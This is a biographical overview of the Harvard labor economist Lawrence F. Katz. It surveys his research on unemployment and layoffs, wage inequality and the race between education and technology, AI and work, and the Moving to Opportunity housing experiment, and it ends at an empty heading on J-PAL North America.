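# The career of the labor economist Lawrence F. Katz

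## Education, posts and early research on unemployment and pay

Lawrence F. Katz (born 1959) is an American labor economist at Harvard University. Labor economics is the study of employment, pay, skills and the policies that affect them. Katz is known among economists for a supply-and-demand account of wage inequality, which he published with Kevin Murphy in 1992, and for long-running experiments that helped poor families move to better neighborhoods. He has also been a journal editor since 1991. In *A Young Person's Guide to Lawrence F. Katz*, Autor and Deming (2023) credit him with two intellectual revolutions, one for each line of research. Both are former students of his, so their assessment is likely to be favorable.

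Katz grew up in Los Angeles and earned his bachelor's degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1981. As an undergraduate, he was hired by a real-estate research center there to survey land-use officials in the 93 jurisdictions of the San Francisco Bay Area. According to an International Monetary Fund profile, his data showed that Proposition 13, a recent California property-tax cut, was leading to tighter limits on building and higher prices. He turned the survey into a senior thesis and a commencement speech about residents who wanted more housing in the region but not near them. His interest in housing and opportunity began with this work, more than a decade before the experiments.

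Katz earned his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1985 under the labor economist Henry Farber. That year he also joined the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private US network of academic economists that circulates working papers and runs research programs. He taught for a year at Berkeley's business school, then moved to Harvard as an assistant professor in 1986. In 1991 he became a full professor there and an editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (QJE), a Harvard-edited journal that ranks among the five most prestigious in economics. He was chief economist of the US Department of Labor from January 1993 to August 1994. Katz (2026), in *Vitae*, dates his present chair, the Elisabeth Allison professorship, to 2003; Autor and Deming give 2002. In 2013 he co-founded J-PAL North America, a research center that supports randomized experiments on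 social policy, and he helped direct it until 2022. He was president of the American Economic Association in 2025.

### Why unemployment rises in recessions

Katz's thesis, *Worker mobility and unemployment* (dated 1986 in MIT's library catalog), is about what makes unemployment rise and fall over the business cycle and how laid-off workers return to work.

Economists usually explained cyclical changes in unemployment by aggregate demand. When spending falls across the economy, employers everywhere need fewer people. In 1982 David Lilien noted that unemployment was high in years when employment growth was very uneven across industries. He argued that demand was moving from some industries to others, leaving workers stranded in between, and estimated that such shifts caused half or more of the cyclical variation in postwar unemployment. This mattered for policy because propping up total spending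 does little for people who are in the wrong industry.

Abraham and Katz (1986), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, showed that an ordinary recession would produce the same pattern. Take an economy with two industries of equal size. Services grow quickly and barely notice recessions; manufacturing grows slowly and suffers badly in them. Write g for an industry's trend growth, c for its sensitivity to the cycle, and d for the economy's growth relative to trend. The unevenness of employment growth is then roughly

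|½(g₁ − g₂) + ½(c₁ − c₂) × d|

Suppose services grow 3 percent a year at trend and manufacturing 1 percent, with cyclical sensitivities of 0.5 and 1.5. In a normal year the measure is 1. When the economy grows two points below trend, services still grow 2 percent while manufacturing shrinks 2 percent, and the measure doubles even though no demand has moved between industries. Abraham and Katz found that slower-growing sectors of the American economy did tend to be more cyclical. Across 11 sectors in 1949–80, the correlation between trend growth and cyclical sensitivity was −0.52.

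The correlation therefore could not distinguish between the two theories, so Abraham and Katz turned to job vacancies, about which the theories made different predictions. If demand is moving between industries, the growing ones should be short of workers, and vacancies should rise along with unemployment. In a general slump, vacancies should fall. The United States had no continuous vacancy series, so they used an index of help-wanted advertisements in 51 city newspapers, divided by total employment. Their estimates imply that when unevenness rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), unemployment was about 0.7 points higher in the same year and vacancies fell, with advertising about 9 percent below its average. British vacancy records for 1961–81 showed the same pattern, though the result was not statistically significant in one of the two versions of that test.

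Autor and Deming call this a definitive rejection of Lilien. That is right about cyclical changes in unemployment but perhaps too strong about unemployment in general. In *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, Brainard and Cutler (1990) built a different measure of reallocation and attributed to it about 40 percent of unemployment on average, and a larger share of long spells. But they too found that cyclical shocks better explained much of the change in unemployment over time, which was the point in dispute.

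### Waiting for the old job

The rest of the thesis concerns laid-off workers who expect their employer to call them back. Economists had mostly left them out of their models and treated every unemployed person as looking for a new job from the first day.

The basic tool is the hazard, the chance that a spell of unemployment ends in a given week if it has lasted until then. Earlier studies had found that the hazard falls as a spell goes on, which could be read as proof that unemployment itself makes workers less likely to leave it, through discouragement or stigma. In *Layoffs, Recall and the Duration of Unemployment*, Katz (1986) split the hazard into two parts that add up to the total: the chance of being recalled to the old job and the chance of taking a new one. He drew 1,055 layoff spells from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same American households over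 time. For the 671 spells in which the worker received unemployment benefits, the percentages leaving in selected four-week periods were as follows.

| Weeks unemployed | Recalled | Took a new job | Total leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 31.5 | 2.8 | 34.3 |
| 9–12 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 16.1 |
| 17–20 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| 25–28 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| 33–36 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 8.3 |

The total falls because recalls become less likely. Over the first six months, the chance of finding a new job nearly quadruples. Katz attributes this rise to workers losing hope of recall. Someone who thinks the plant will probably reopen has little reason to look hard or to accept a worse job. With each week that passes without a call, the worker thinks recall is less likely, searches more and becomes more willing to accept a worse job. The bump at 25–28 weeks comes from benefits running out, which happened at about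 26 weeks in most states. Workers without benefits show no such bump.

Workers with good prospects tend to leave unemployment first, so those who remain have worse prospects on average than the original group. This selection lowers the measured hazard over time, so it would have understated the rise Katz found in the new-job hazard. He was more cautious about the falling recall rate, which selection alone might produce. Other comparisons fit the explanation that laid-off workers were waiting to be recalled. Each additional year in the old job lowered the new-job hazard by about 17 percent, and workers whose plant had closed, who had no recall to wait for, found new jobs at a rate roughly 80 percent higher than comparable laid-off workers.

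The household survey did not record what workers had expected. In *Unemployment Insurance, Recall Expectations, and Unemployment Outcomes*, Katz and Meyer (1990) used data on 1,499 benefit recipients in Missouri and Pennsylvania, who said when they filed their claims whether they expected their employers to recall them. Three quarters expected recall, though only 18 percent had a definite date. Of those who expected recall, 72 percent went back. Those who expected recall but had not gone back made up 21 percent of the sample and accounted for about 34 percent of all weeks of unemployment. People who expected recall spent an average of 5.7 hours a week looking for work, compared with 12 hours for the others.

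Temporary layoffs account for 32 percent of the weeks of unemployment in the sample if one counts only spells that ended in recall, but 64 percent if one counts everyone who initially expected to be recalled. The sample covers two states and claims filed between October and March, when seasonal layoffs are common, and Katz and Meyer say that this somewhat overstates both shares. They checked administrative records from five states over a longer period and found the same ordering. Recalls were still common in a later economy less dependent on manufacturing. In *Recall and Unemployment* (2013), Fujita and Moscarini used data for 1990–2011 and found that over 40 percent of workers who left a job for unemployment returned to the same employer. They also found that the rate of leaving unemployment no longer fell with time out of work once they excluded recalls.

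### Layoffs and lemons

How workers lost a job may matter if they never go back to it. Gibbons and Katz (1991), in *Layoffs and Lemons*, took this idea from George Akerlof's work on used cars, in which buyers suspect any car that its owner wants to sell. An employer knows how good its workers are, while other employers can only guess. If a firm chooses whom to lay off, it will drop the weakest, so other employers will infer that laid-off workers are less able. A plant closure puts everyone out of work, so employers can infer much less from it about any one worker. In the model, a worker from a closed plant gets a new wage equal to the average ability of the whole workforce, while a laid-off worker gets a wage equal to the lower average ability of those below the firm's cutoff.

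The firm does not keep its weak workers on low pay, because it would then be tempted to keep its good workers on the same low pay. Outside employers would know this and bid for anyone it kept.

The theory predicts that laid-off workers will earn less in their next job than similar workers from closed plants and take longer to find it, but that the two groups will have earned the same beforehand. Gibbons and Katz tested this on 3,427 men in the Displaced Workers Supplements of 1984 and 1986, government surveys of people who had permanently lost a job. They expected the effect mainly among white-collar workers, since union contracts often force employers to lay off blue-collar workers by seniority, which reveals nothing about ability. Among white-collar men, the wage loss was 5.5 percentage points larger after a layoff than after a closure, while earlier wages hardly differed. Laid-off workers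 were also out of work about 25 percent longer, although Gibbons and Katz attribute only part of this to the lemons effect.

The white-collar estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, which puts it at the edge of statistical significance. The blue-collar estimate was 2.4 points, and the difference between the two is smaller than its margin of error. However, a big closure puts many job seekers into the local labor market at once, which should hurt the workers it displaces and would hide some of the effect. Hu and Taber (2011) later found a more serious problem in *Displacement, Asymmetric Information, and Heterogeneous Human Capital*. They compared men and women and different racial groups, and found that the basic prediction held only for white men. If employers read layoffs as the model supposes, it isn't obvious why they would do so only for white men, and Hu and Taber had to add differences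 in workers' skills to the model.

Katz also studied how regions recover from economic shocks. In "Regional Evolutions" (1992), he and the macroeconomist Olivier Blanchard examined some 40 years of data on the American states. According to the IMF profile, they found that a state's unemployment takes five to seven years to come back down after a bad shock, and that it falls largely because people leave, while employers create few new jobs. Autor and Deming add a caution from later research by Amior and Manning (2018), who argue that bad shocks tend to recur in the same places over decades.

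### Does pay clear the market?

Katz spent much of his first decade as an economist on evidence against the simplest theory of the labor market, in which pay adjusts until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, and equally able workers earn the same for equally pleasant work. In efficiency wage theory, a popular alternative in the 1980s, an employer deliberately pays above the market rate so that workers have something to lose if they slack off. The extra pay is a rent, meaning pay beyond what it would take to attract the worker, and it shuts out people who would gladly do the job for less. Katz reviewed the theory in 1986. Autor and Deming read his verdict as, more or less, "intriguing but inconclusive" and think it still holds.

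Industry pay was the broadest evidence for rents. Krueger and Summers, in *Reflections on the Inter-Industry Wage Structure*, had found that the same industries pay well across periods, countries and kinds of workers, and that these industries tend to be profitable and have a lot of capital and market power. Katz and Summers (1989), in *Industry Rents*, combined industry data on pay and trade with data on research spending, and argued that rents are widespread. On this view, "good jobs" and "bad jobs" are real categories, and a government might have a reason to favor industries that offer good jobs. But high-paying industries may hire better workers, in ways that surveys don't record. A secretary at an oil company may earn more than one at a restaurant chain because she is better at the work. Controls for schooling and experience can't rule this out, and Katz returned to the problem with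 Gibbons in a 1992 article. Autor and Deming say that the findings on rents lay largely dormant until much larger datasets gave economists a clearer view of them.

Holzer, Katz and Krueger (1991), in *Job Queues and Wages*, looked for more direct evidence in data on job applications. Openings at exactly the minimum wage drew more applicants than openings that paid slightly more or slightly less. If employers had offset the legal minimum by cutting benefits or demanding harder work, those jobs would have been no more attractive than jobs with similar pay. Large firms, heavily unionized firms and firms in high-wage industries also drew more applicants. The result for high-wage industries may be weak evidence, because a well-paid job attracts many people who have no chance of getting it. That does less to explain the spike at the minimum, since jobs paying slightly more drew fewer applicants.

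In *The Effect of the Minimum Wage on the Fast Food Industry* (1992), Katz and Krueger used a survey of Texas restaurants around the federal minimum wage increases of 1990 and 1991. They found that after the 1991 increase, employment rose at the restaurants that had to raise pay the most, relative to the rest, and that meal prices had no apparent connection to the wage changes. Standard theory predicts that those restaurants would cut the most workers and raise their prices. Few restaurants used a lower legal rate for young workers, even though most had been paying less than the new minimum.

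The comparison is the study's weak point, because the restaurants that paid least before the increase might have been about to grow anyway. A study of one industry in one state also can't show what happened to low-wage employment as a whole. David Neumark and William Wascher, who compared states over time, concluded that minimum wages reduce employment. Katz, Krueger and David Card disputed their analysis in a 1994 comment.

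## Explaining wage inequality with Murphy, Goldin, Autor, Krueger and Kearney

In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman published *The Overeducated American*, which argued that the United States was sending too many people to college. He cited a fall in the college wage premium, which is how much more college graduates earn than high-school graduates. The premium began to rise again in 1979. Among workers in their first five years on the job, college graduates earned 61 percent more than high-school graduates in 1969, 44 percent more in 1979 and 82 percent more in 1987.

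Economists had proposed many explanations for rising wage inequality in the 1980s, including computers, imports, weaker unions and a federal minimum wage that was losing value to inflation. Katz and Murphy (1992) argued in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* that an explanation should also account for wage changes in the 1970s. Katz told the Harvard Gazette, in *Lawrence Katz named Citation Laureate* (2025), that he and Kevin Murphy began the project in 1989, when Katz was visiting the University of Chicago.

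### The Katz–Murphy model

Katz and Murphy pooled data from a government household survey for 1963 to 1987, covering about 1.4 million workers. They sorted these workers into 64 groups by sex, education and experience, then compared each group's change in hours worked with its change in pay. If employers' demand had stayed the same, relative pay should have fallen for the groups that grew fastest, as it did in the 1970s. In 1963–71 and 1979–87, however, the groups that grew faster also tended to gain in relative pay. Changes in supply alone can't explain this, so demand must have been shifting toward those groups.

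To see how steadily it had moved, Katz and Murphy reduced the workforce to two kinds of labor, college and high-school. They counted a person with some college as roughly 0.3 of a college graduate and 0.7 of a high-school graduate. Relative supply is the amount of work that the college group does divided by the amount that the high-school group does. They fitted one equation to the 25 annual observations:

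log(college wage ÷ high-school wage) = −0.709 × log(relative supply) + 0.033 × year + constant

The first coefficient means that a 1 percent rise in relative supply lowers the wage ratio by about 0.7 percent. Its inverse, 1.41, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with another when relative pay changes. The second coefficient, which stands for demand, means that the wage ratio would have grown by about 3.3 percent a year if relative supply had stayed fixed. Katz and Murphy thought that much of this growth reflected skill-biased technological change, meaning new technology that raises the relative demand for more educated workers. But the equation contains no measure of technology, and the trend would also capture the effect of anything else that rose steadily.

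If relative supply grows 5 percent a year, the wage ratio changes by 3.3 − 0.709 × 5, or about −0.2 percent a year, and is 2 percent lower after eight years. If supply grows only 2.5 percent a year, the ratio rises by 3.3 − 0.709 × 2.5, or about 1.5 percent a year, and is 13 percent higher after eight years. Demand grows at the same pace in both cases. The ratio stays constant when supply grows about 4.7 percent a year, which is close to the actual average for 1963–87.

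The relative supply of college-educated workers in America grew faster than its average in the 1970s and more slowly in the 1980s, so the model produces a falling college wage premium and then a rising one, even with demand growing at a steady pace. Autor and Deming say that many scholars misremember the paper and cite it as evidence that technology suddenly began to favor educated workers in the 1980s. Demand for those workers had already been rising for decades, and the change in the 1980s was that their supply grew more slowly.

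Katz and Murphy were more cautious than this summary suggests. They were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 observations, each closely related to the one before. The equation also fitted worst from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, when the premium turned. Whether demand grew steadily depends on the elasticity. If it is 1 or lower, the implied growth in demand is fairly even, but at moderate or high values, growth slows in the 1970s and speeds up in the 1980s. In his slides for *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, Katz compared the years after 1980 with 1939–79 and attributed about three quarters of the change to slower growth in supply and one quarter to faster growth in demand.

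Imports explained only a small part of the gap. Katz and Murphy estimated that between 1979 and 1985 trade lowered demand for women who hadn't finished high school by 2 to 4 percent, and changed demand for every other group by 1.5 percent or less.

### Goldin and the high school movement

Demand for educated workers had been rising since at least the 1940s, and Katz and Claudia Goldin, a Harvard economic historian who is also his wife, investigated when the rise began. Early factories had reduced demand for skilled craftsmen by replacing them with machines and unskilled labor. In "The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity" (1998), Goldin and Katz placed the turn in the early twentieth century, when manufacturing grew more complicated. Manufacturers in the advanced industries of the day, such as rubber, plate glass, gasoline and canned condensed milk, wanted workers with a high-school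 education. Goldin and Katz estimated that demand for skill grew as fast in 1909–29 as in the 1980s and 1990s.

Yet inequality fell in the earlier period, which Goldin and Katz attributed to the high school movement, a wave of local school building that began around 1910. According to the IMF profile, they found the campaign materials of local school boards, which pushed the movement harder in rural areas than in cities. In *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure*, they concluded that pay gaps narrowed for most of the century because the supply of skills grew even faster than the demand for them.

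Their 2008 book, *The Race between Education and Technology*, applies this account to the whole century. The title comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who described inequality in the 1970s as the outcome of such a race. According to Katz (2025), the paper for the Jackson Hole talk, Americans born in 1951 had 13.2 years of schooling by age 30, against 7.3 for those born in 1876, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. The gain slowed to 0.27 years per decade for people born between 1951 and 1993. Goldin and Katz blame the country for failing to do for college what it had done for high school. In Clement's *Interview with Lawrence Katz* (2017), Katz pointed out that California had gained some 15 million people over the previous 40 years, while its state university system had added one undergraduate campus.

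One country's history can fit many explanations, so comparisons with other countries matter. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, a transcript of the Jackson Hole session, Katz called Canada an excellent example. Demand there shifted much as it did in the United States, but Canada kept expanding access to college and did not see the same growth in inequality. This is better evidence than a trend within one country, but Canadian unions also stayed stronger over the same decades, and the comparison can't fully separate their effect from that of college access.

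### Computers and the middle of the job ladder

While Katz and Alan Krueger were working together on the minimum wage, they also shared an interest in computers. Krueger had found that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 percent more than similar people who didn't. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke then showed that the same was true of people in Germany who used pencils at work. Employers were presumably giving both tools to workers who would have earned more anyway.

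In "Computing Inequality" (1998), David Autor, Katz and Krueger avoided the pencil problem by comparing industries instead of individuals. Industries that used computers more heavily had shifted faster toward college-educated workers. The comparison did not rule out that industries already upgrading their workforces were the ones that bought computers.

Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can spell out step by step. Many of these tasks were in clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Computers help managers and engineers, but for a long time they could do little of the work of cleaning rooms or caring for patients. Consistent with this, Autor, Katz and the economist Melissa Kearney found in articles of 2006 and 2008 that American employment in the 1990s grew faster at the top and bottom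 of the job ladder than in the middle. They called this polarization, a term that Maarten Goos and Alan Manning had used for Britain.

The Katz–Murphy model does not easily explain polarization because it has only two kinds of worker and lets technology favor one of them. In their articles with Kearney, Katz and Autor also found that demand for college workers seemed to grow more slowly after the early 1990s, just as computers were spreading. *What Does Human Capital Do?*, Acemoglu and Autor's (2012) review of the 2008 book, proposed separating workers' skills from the tasks they do, so that a model could let machines take over some tasks rather than simply help one group of workers.

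### The minimum wage and bargaining power

Other economists doubted that technology was the main cause. David Card and John DiNardo argued in 2002 that inequality rose mostly in the early 1980s and then leveled off, although computers kept improving. The sharp fall in the real value of the minimum wage in those years matched the timing much better. Thomas Lemieux added in 2006 that part of the later increase came from changes in the makeup of the workforce. Pay varies more among older and college-educated workers than among young people who left school early, so measured inequality rises as the workforce grows older and more educated, even if employers pay each kind of worker as before.

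Autor, Katz and Kearney replied in 2008 in an article subtitled "Revising the Revisionists". They split the wage distribution at the median. In the bottom half, inequality jumped in the early 1980s and then stopped growing or shrank, much as Card and DiNardo had described. In the top half it grew steadily from 1980, even after they held the makeup of the workforce fixed. The minimum wage can't plausibly explain a widening gap between well-paid workers and those in the middle, because hardly anyone in either group earns close to it.

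That reply works for the top half of the wage distribution but concedes a good deal about the bottom. Katz has since conceded a little more. His 2025 slides cite research by Jonathan Vogel, who added the minimum wage to the supply-and-demand model and found that this reduced the puzzling slowdown in demand since the 1990s. Katz never left institutions out, however. *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality* (Katz and Autor, 1999) treats pay as the result of supply, demand and institutions such as unions and minimum wages.

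Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) that policy choices held down pay for most workers by shifting power to employers, and that technology had little to do with it. Their report was published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions. The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. Bivens and Zipperer ask why pay grew slowly for most people, while the Katz–Murphy model explains the ratio between two groups' pay and would give the same answer if both had stagnated. The two accounts do conflict over the gap itself, where the education account is much stronger for the 1980s and 1990s than for the years since.

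Katz has also studied employers' role in inequality. With Autor and others, he found that labor's share of national income fell largely because sales moved toward "superstar" firms, which spend a smaller share of their revenue on pay. He told Clement that this shift was not the main source of inequality. He gave more weight to large companies contracting out their janitors and cafeteria workers, who no longer share in the companies' profits.

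### The gig-work estimate

The government had not surveyed work outside ordinary employment since 2005, so it was hard to know how much of it there was. Katz and Krueger ran their own version of the survey in late 2015, using an online panel, and counted temporary-agency workers, on-call workers, contract workers and freelancers. *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (Katz and Krueger 2019) reports that these groups' share of all workers rose from 10.7 percent in 2005 to possibly as high as 15.8 percent in late 2015. Katz and Krueger found that online platforms accounted for very little of the rise, but people widely cited the estimate, which had circulated since 2016, as proof that the gig economy was taking over.

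The government repeated its survey in 2017 and found a share of about 10 percent, slightly lower than in 2005. In *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, Katz and Krueger compared the surveys with tax records and concluded that the share had probably risen only modestly, by one or two percentage points rather than the five they had first estimated. The weak job market of 2015 had inflated their first figure, since some people freelance when they can't find a regular job. The government's figure may be too low, because one person often answers for the whole household and may not know about a relative's side work. Route Fifty (2019) interpreted the revision as a sign that Uber and similar companies were not greatly changing how Americans make a living.

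### How much does education explain?

Katz has given several figures for how much of the rise in inequality comes from the growing rewards to education, and they contradict each other less than they seem to.

| Source | Period | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Clement | 1980 to about 2013 | about two thirds, leaving out the top 0.5 percent of earners |
| IMF | since 1980 | 50 to 60 percent |
| Katz | 1980–2000 | 75 percent |
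| Katz | 2000–2023 | 33 percent |
| Katz, slides | since 1980 | 54 percent |

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. The average of 75 and 33 is 54, so the figure for the whole span is what one would expect if inequality rose about equally before and after 2000. Leaving out the very highest earners raises the share, because education explains little of their gains. The estimate for the later period has also fallen as more data became available. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) had put it at 38 percent for 2000–2017 in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*.

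The "three-quarters" that Katz mentioned to the Harvard Gazette goes back to his 1994 work with Freeman, which tried to explain the 1980s increase in wage inequality. It is easy to confuse with the three-quarters figure on his slides, which compares supply with demand and does not measure how much of total inequality either one explains.

All the shares in the table come from an accounting exercise that holds the rewards to education at their starting level and calculates how much of the increase in inequality disappears. The exercise does not show why the rewards rose. Weaker unions could also have widened the college premium, and their effect would be counted in education's share.

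### Remote work and artificial intelligence

The model has also become less accurate. When Katz extends the 2008 version to the 2020s, it predicts a higher college premium than the actual one, which has been flat since 2015. The gap is largest after the pandemic. On his slides he lists remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons, each with a question mark. About 40 percent of college-educated workers still work remotely, compared with under 10 percent of high-school graduates. If college graduates accept somewhat lower pay for the chance to work at home, the measured premium would understate their advantage, though this is only one possible explanation.

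Katz wants to keep the model of a race between education and technology but revise parts of it. He wants to stop treating graduates as a single group. At Jackson Hole he said that the United States had expanded college "on the cheap", through less selective schools, and that pay was falling at the bottom of the college group while the rewards to postgraduate training had risen a great deal. He also wants the model to account for how jobs combine different tasks. Satellite navigation took over the part of a taxi driver's job that required the most knowledge, which let more people do the job and made the knowledge worth less. Software that takes over only the simple parts of a job can have the opposite effect and raise the pay of the experts who remain.

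AI makes this harder to predict because it learns from examples instead of following steps a programmer has spelled out, so it can take on the non-routine work, such as writing and analysis, that earlier computers left to graduates. Katz described two scenarios to the IMF in 2023. AI might mainly help people who are already in advanced, well-paid professions, which would widen inequality. Or it might substitute for their expertise and make it less scarce, which would help middle-skill workers relative to elite professionals. In the 1992 equation, the upward trend in demand would continue under the first scenario and weaken or reverse under the second.

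Early experiments tend to support the second. Katz's slides cite studies of writing, customer support and software development in which novices and less skilled workers gained most from AI. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) describes another, in which highly educated people did much better than others on a workplace-style problem, but the gap shrank substantially when both groups had AI. However, these experiments measure how well people do a task they still have, so they can't show whether an employer who could get the same work from a novice would keep hiring the novice.

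At Jackson Hole, the Stanford economist Chad Jones said that when tractors replaced farm workers, factories were there to hire them, and asked Katz where people would go if AI could do most cognitive work and robots kept improving. Katz answered that he worried more about what Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call so-so automation, which is just good enough to replace workers but not productive enough to create much new work. He thought highly productive AI would also create jobs. Driverless long-haul trucks, for example, would eliminate jobs on the highway but might increase trade between regions and so the need for short-haul drivers. He said the net effect was still an open question. His answer depends on there being some work left that people do better or more cheaply than machines, which might not be true in the future Jones asked about.

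Katz also served on the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), first released in late 2024. The committee considered unemployment hard to forecast, and noted that official projections have the American population growing by only 0.3 percent a year to 2053. Slow growth in the workforce would make it easier to absorb workers displaced by AI. Katz gave his address on neighborhoods and opportunity in January 2026, according to the program in the American Economic Association's *2026 Awards & Presidential Address* (2026).

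In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations, and the gap had been widening. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Katz and Murphy had found a similar pattern in pay, which swung much more for young workers than for older ones in the 1970s and 1980s. They pointed to Freeman's explanation that seniority rules and firm-specific skills protect established workers, so a change in demand affects new entrants first.

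## The Labor Department, housing experiments and J-PAL North America

Suppose a city offers free job training and wants to know whether it works. Two years later, the people who enrolled earn $22,000 a year on average, while people of the same age and schooling who did not enroll earn $26,000. The training may still have helped. Many people enroll because they have just lost a job, and without the course these trainees might have earned only $20,000. Economists call this the selection problem: people who enter a program differ from those who don't, often in ways that no survey records. A simple comparison mixes two quantities:

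trainees' earnings − other people's earnings = effect of the training + gap that would have existed anyway

In the example, the trainees started $6,000 behind and gained $2,000, so they still earn $4,000 less. The comparison can also overstate the effect of training if unusually motivated people enroll. A randomized experiment removes the bias in either direction by assigning people to the program by lot. The two groups then differ only by chance, so on average there is no prior gap, and the difference in later earnings measures the effect of the training.

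In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether statistical adjustment could replace random assignment. Imbens and Xu, in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe how he started from National Supported Work, a 1970s experiment that had raised earnings by about $900 a year. He replaced the control group with workers from national surveys and tried to get the same answer. The results were unreliable. In a subset of the data that economists still use to test new methods, trainees earned $1,794 more than the control group but about $8,500 less than people in one of the surveys.

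### At the Labor Department

Katz was chief economist of the Labor Department in 1993–94, under Bill Clinton's labor secretary, Robert Reich. The Harvard Gazette calls him the first person to hold the post, though Katz lists it in his CV without saying he was the first.

Katz testified to the House Ways and Means Committee in December 1993 on disadvantaged workers, and to a Senate committee in March 1994 on the results of evaluations of government training programs. The Labor Department published its own review of such evaluations, *What's Working (and What's Not)*, in 1995, after he had left. He wrote it with two colleagues and Alan Krueger, who had succeeded him as chief economist. Results in the wider research on these programs were mixed, with few large and lasting gains in earnings.

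Katz told the Harvard Gazette that the job had confirmed the value of knowing the historical facts, which he had learned from his supply-and-demand work with Murphy. It also showed him how much clear experimental evidence mattered in policy debates. He soon had a chance to help design an experiment.

### Moving to Opportunity

In 1992, soon after the Los Angeles riots, Congress passed a housing bill that included money for trying new approaches to urban poverty. The Department of Housing and Urban Development used some of that money for Moving to Opportunity, which officials from several agencies planned. Autor and Deming call Katz one of its principal architects.

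The experiment began in 1994 in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. It enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in neighborhoods where more than 40 percent of people were poor. A lottery gave some families a rent voucher they could use only in a low-poverty neighborhood, along with counseling on finding a home there. Other families won an ordinary voucher they could use anywhere. The control group got no new voucher and kept its existing housing support.

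Planners expected about a third of the families with low-poverty vouchers to manage the move. Katz told Clement that almost half did, with more success in Los Angeles and Baltimore than in the tighter housing markets of New York, Chicago and Boston.

The lottery decided who received a voucher, but families decided whether to use it. Those who found a willing landlord may have been better organized or more determined than those who didn't, so comparing only the movers with the control group would bring the selection problem back. The researchers therefore compared everyone who was offered a voucher with the control group, including families who never moved. This gives the effect of the offer. The effect of moving follows from a division:

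effect of moving = effect of the offer ÷ share of families who used the voucher

If the offer of a voucher raises average earnings by $1,000 and half the families move, moving raises the earnings of those families by an average of $2,000. The calculation assumes that the offer has no effect on families who don't move.

The planners hoped mainly to help the parents, most of them Black single mothers. The economist John Kain and the sociologist William Julius Wilson had argued that residents of poor city neighborhoods lived too far from good jobs. But early results from Boston, which Katz, Jeffrey Kling and Jeffrey Liebman published in 2001, showed no effect on adults' employment, earnings or use of welfare. Families with vouchers did feel safer, healthier and happier. Their sons had fewer behavior problems, and their children were less likely to be victims of crime.

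A 2007 analysis of all five cities, four to seven years after the lottery, again found no economic gain for adults. The new neighborhoods did not have more jobs available, and fewer than 10 percent of the voucher families said they had found work through a neighbor. Few had moved for work. Katz told Clement that when the researchers asked families at the start why they wanted to move, most talked about safety, their children or better housing.

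The program benefited adults mostly in health and well-being rather than earnings, and the health benefits lasted. Ten to 15 years after the lottery, Katz and his colleagues found less extreme obesity and diabetes among adults in the voucher groups (2011). They also estimated that a 10-percentage-point fall in the neighborhood poverty rate improved people's sense of well-being as much as an extra $10,000 of annual income (2012).

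### Was the treatment too weak?

In 2008 the sociologists Susan Clampet-Lundquist and Douglas Massey argued that Moving to Opportunity could not show whether neighborhoods affect people's economic prospects. Many families never used their vouchers, and many who did moved to places that were not dramatically less poor or segregated. Katz and his co-authors replied the same year that the experiment was a real test of neighborhood effects and that researchers should try to understand its surprising results instead of dismissing them.

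Dividing by the share of families who moved addresses the complaint about unused vouchers, though it makes the estimates somewhat less precise. It doesn't address the complaint that the moves were too small. An experiment can measure only the effects of moves that families actually made, so a finding of no effect on adult earnings leaves open what a move to a much richer area would do.

The children's results weakened the objection that the moves were too weak to matter. In 2016 Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Katz linked the experiment to federal tax records through 2012, when many of the children had grown up. Adults still showed no gain, and the moves may have been too weak to change what they earned. But children whose families moved before they turned 13 earned about 30 percent more as young adults than they would have otherwise. They were also more likely to attend college and less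 likely to become single parents. Since only about half of the families offered a low-poverty voucher used it, the earnings gain across all the young children in that group would be roughly 15 percent.

Children who were 13 or older at the time of the lottery did not gain. The estimates for them were negative but imprecise. Chetty, Hendren and Katz explained the difference with a simple model, in which each year in a better neighborhood adds a fixed benefit and the move itself has a one-time cost:

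net gain = yearly benefit × years of childhood left − cost of moving

A child who moves to a better neighborhood at 6 has 12 years before turning 18 to make up for losing friends and changing schools, compared with three years for a child who moves at 15. If the benefit and harm are equal for a child who moves at about 13, the harm of moving is about as large as the benefit of five years in a better neighborhood.

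Researchers who split a sample by age after two decades of disappointing results may find a favorable group by luck. Chetty and Hendren reduced this worry in 2018 with a study of more than seven million families who had moved across the United States. Children's outcomes again improved with each year they spent in a better area. The study did not assign families by lottery, but its sample was far too large for chance to explain the pattern.

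Katz also described to Clement an earlier sign of change, from a study of voice recordings led by the linguist John Rickford. The study found that children who had moved when young used less African American vernacular English with a middle-class interviewer, though their test scores had hardly changed. Katz thought the children had learned something about getting along in a different setting that the tests did not measure.

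### J-PAL North America and experiments on jobs

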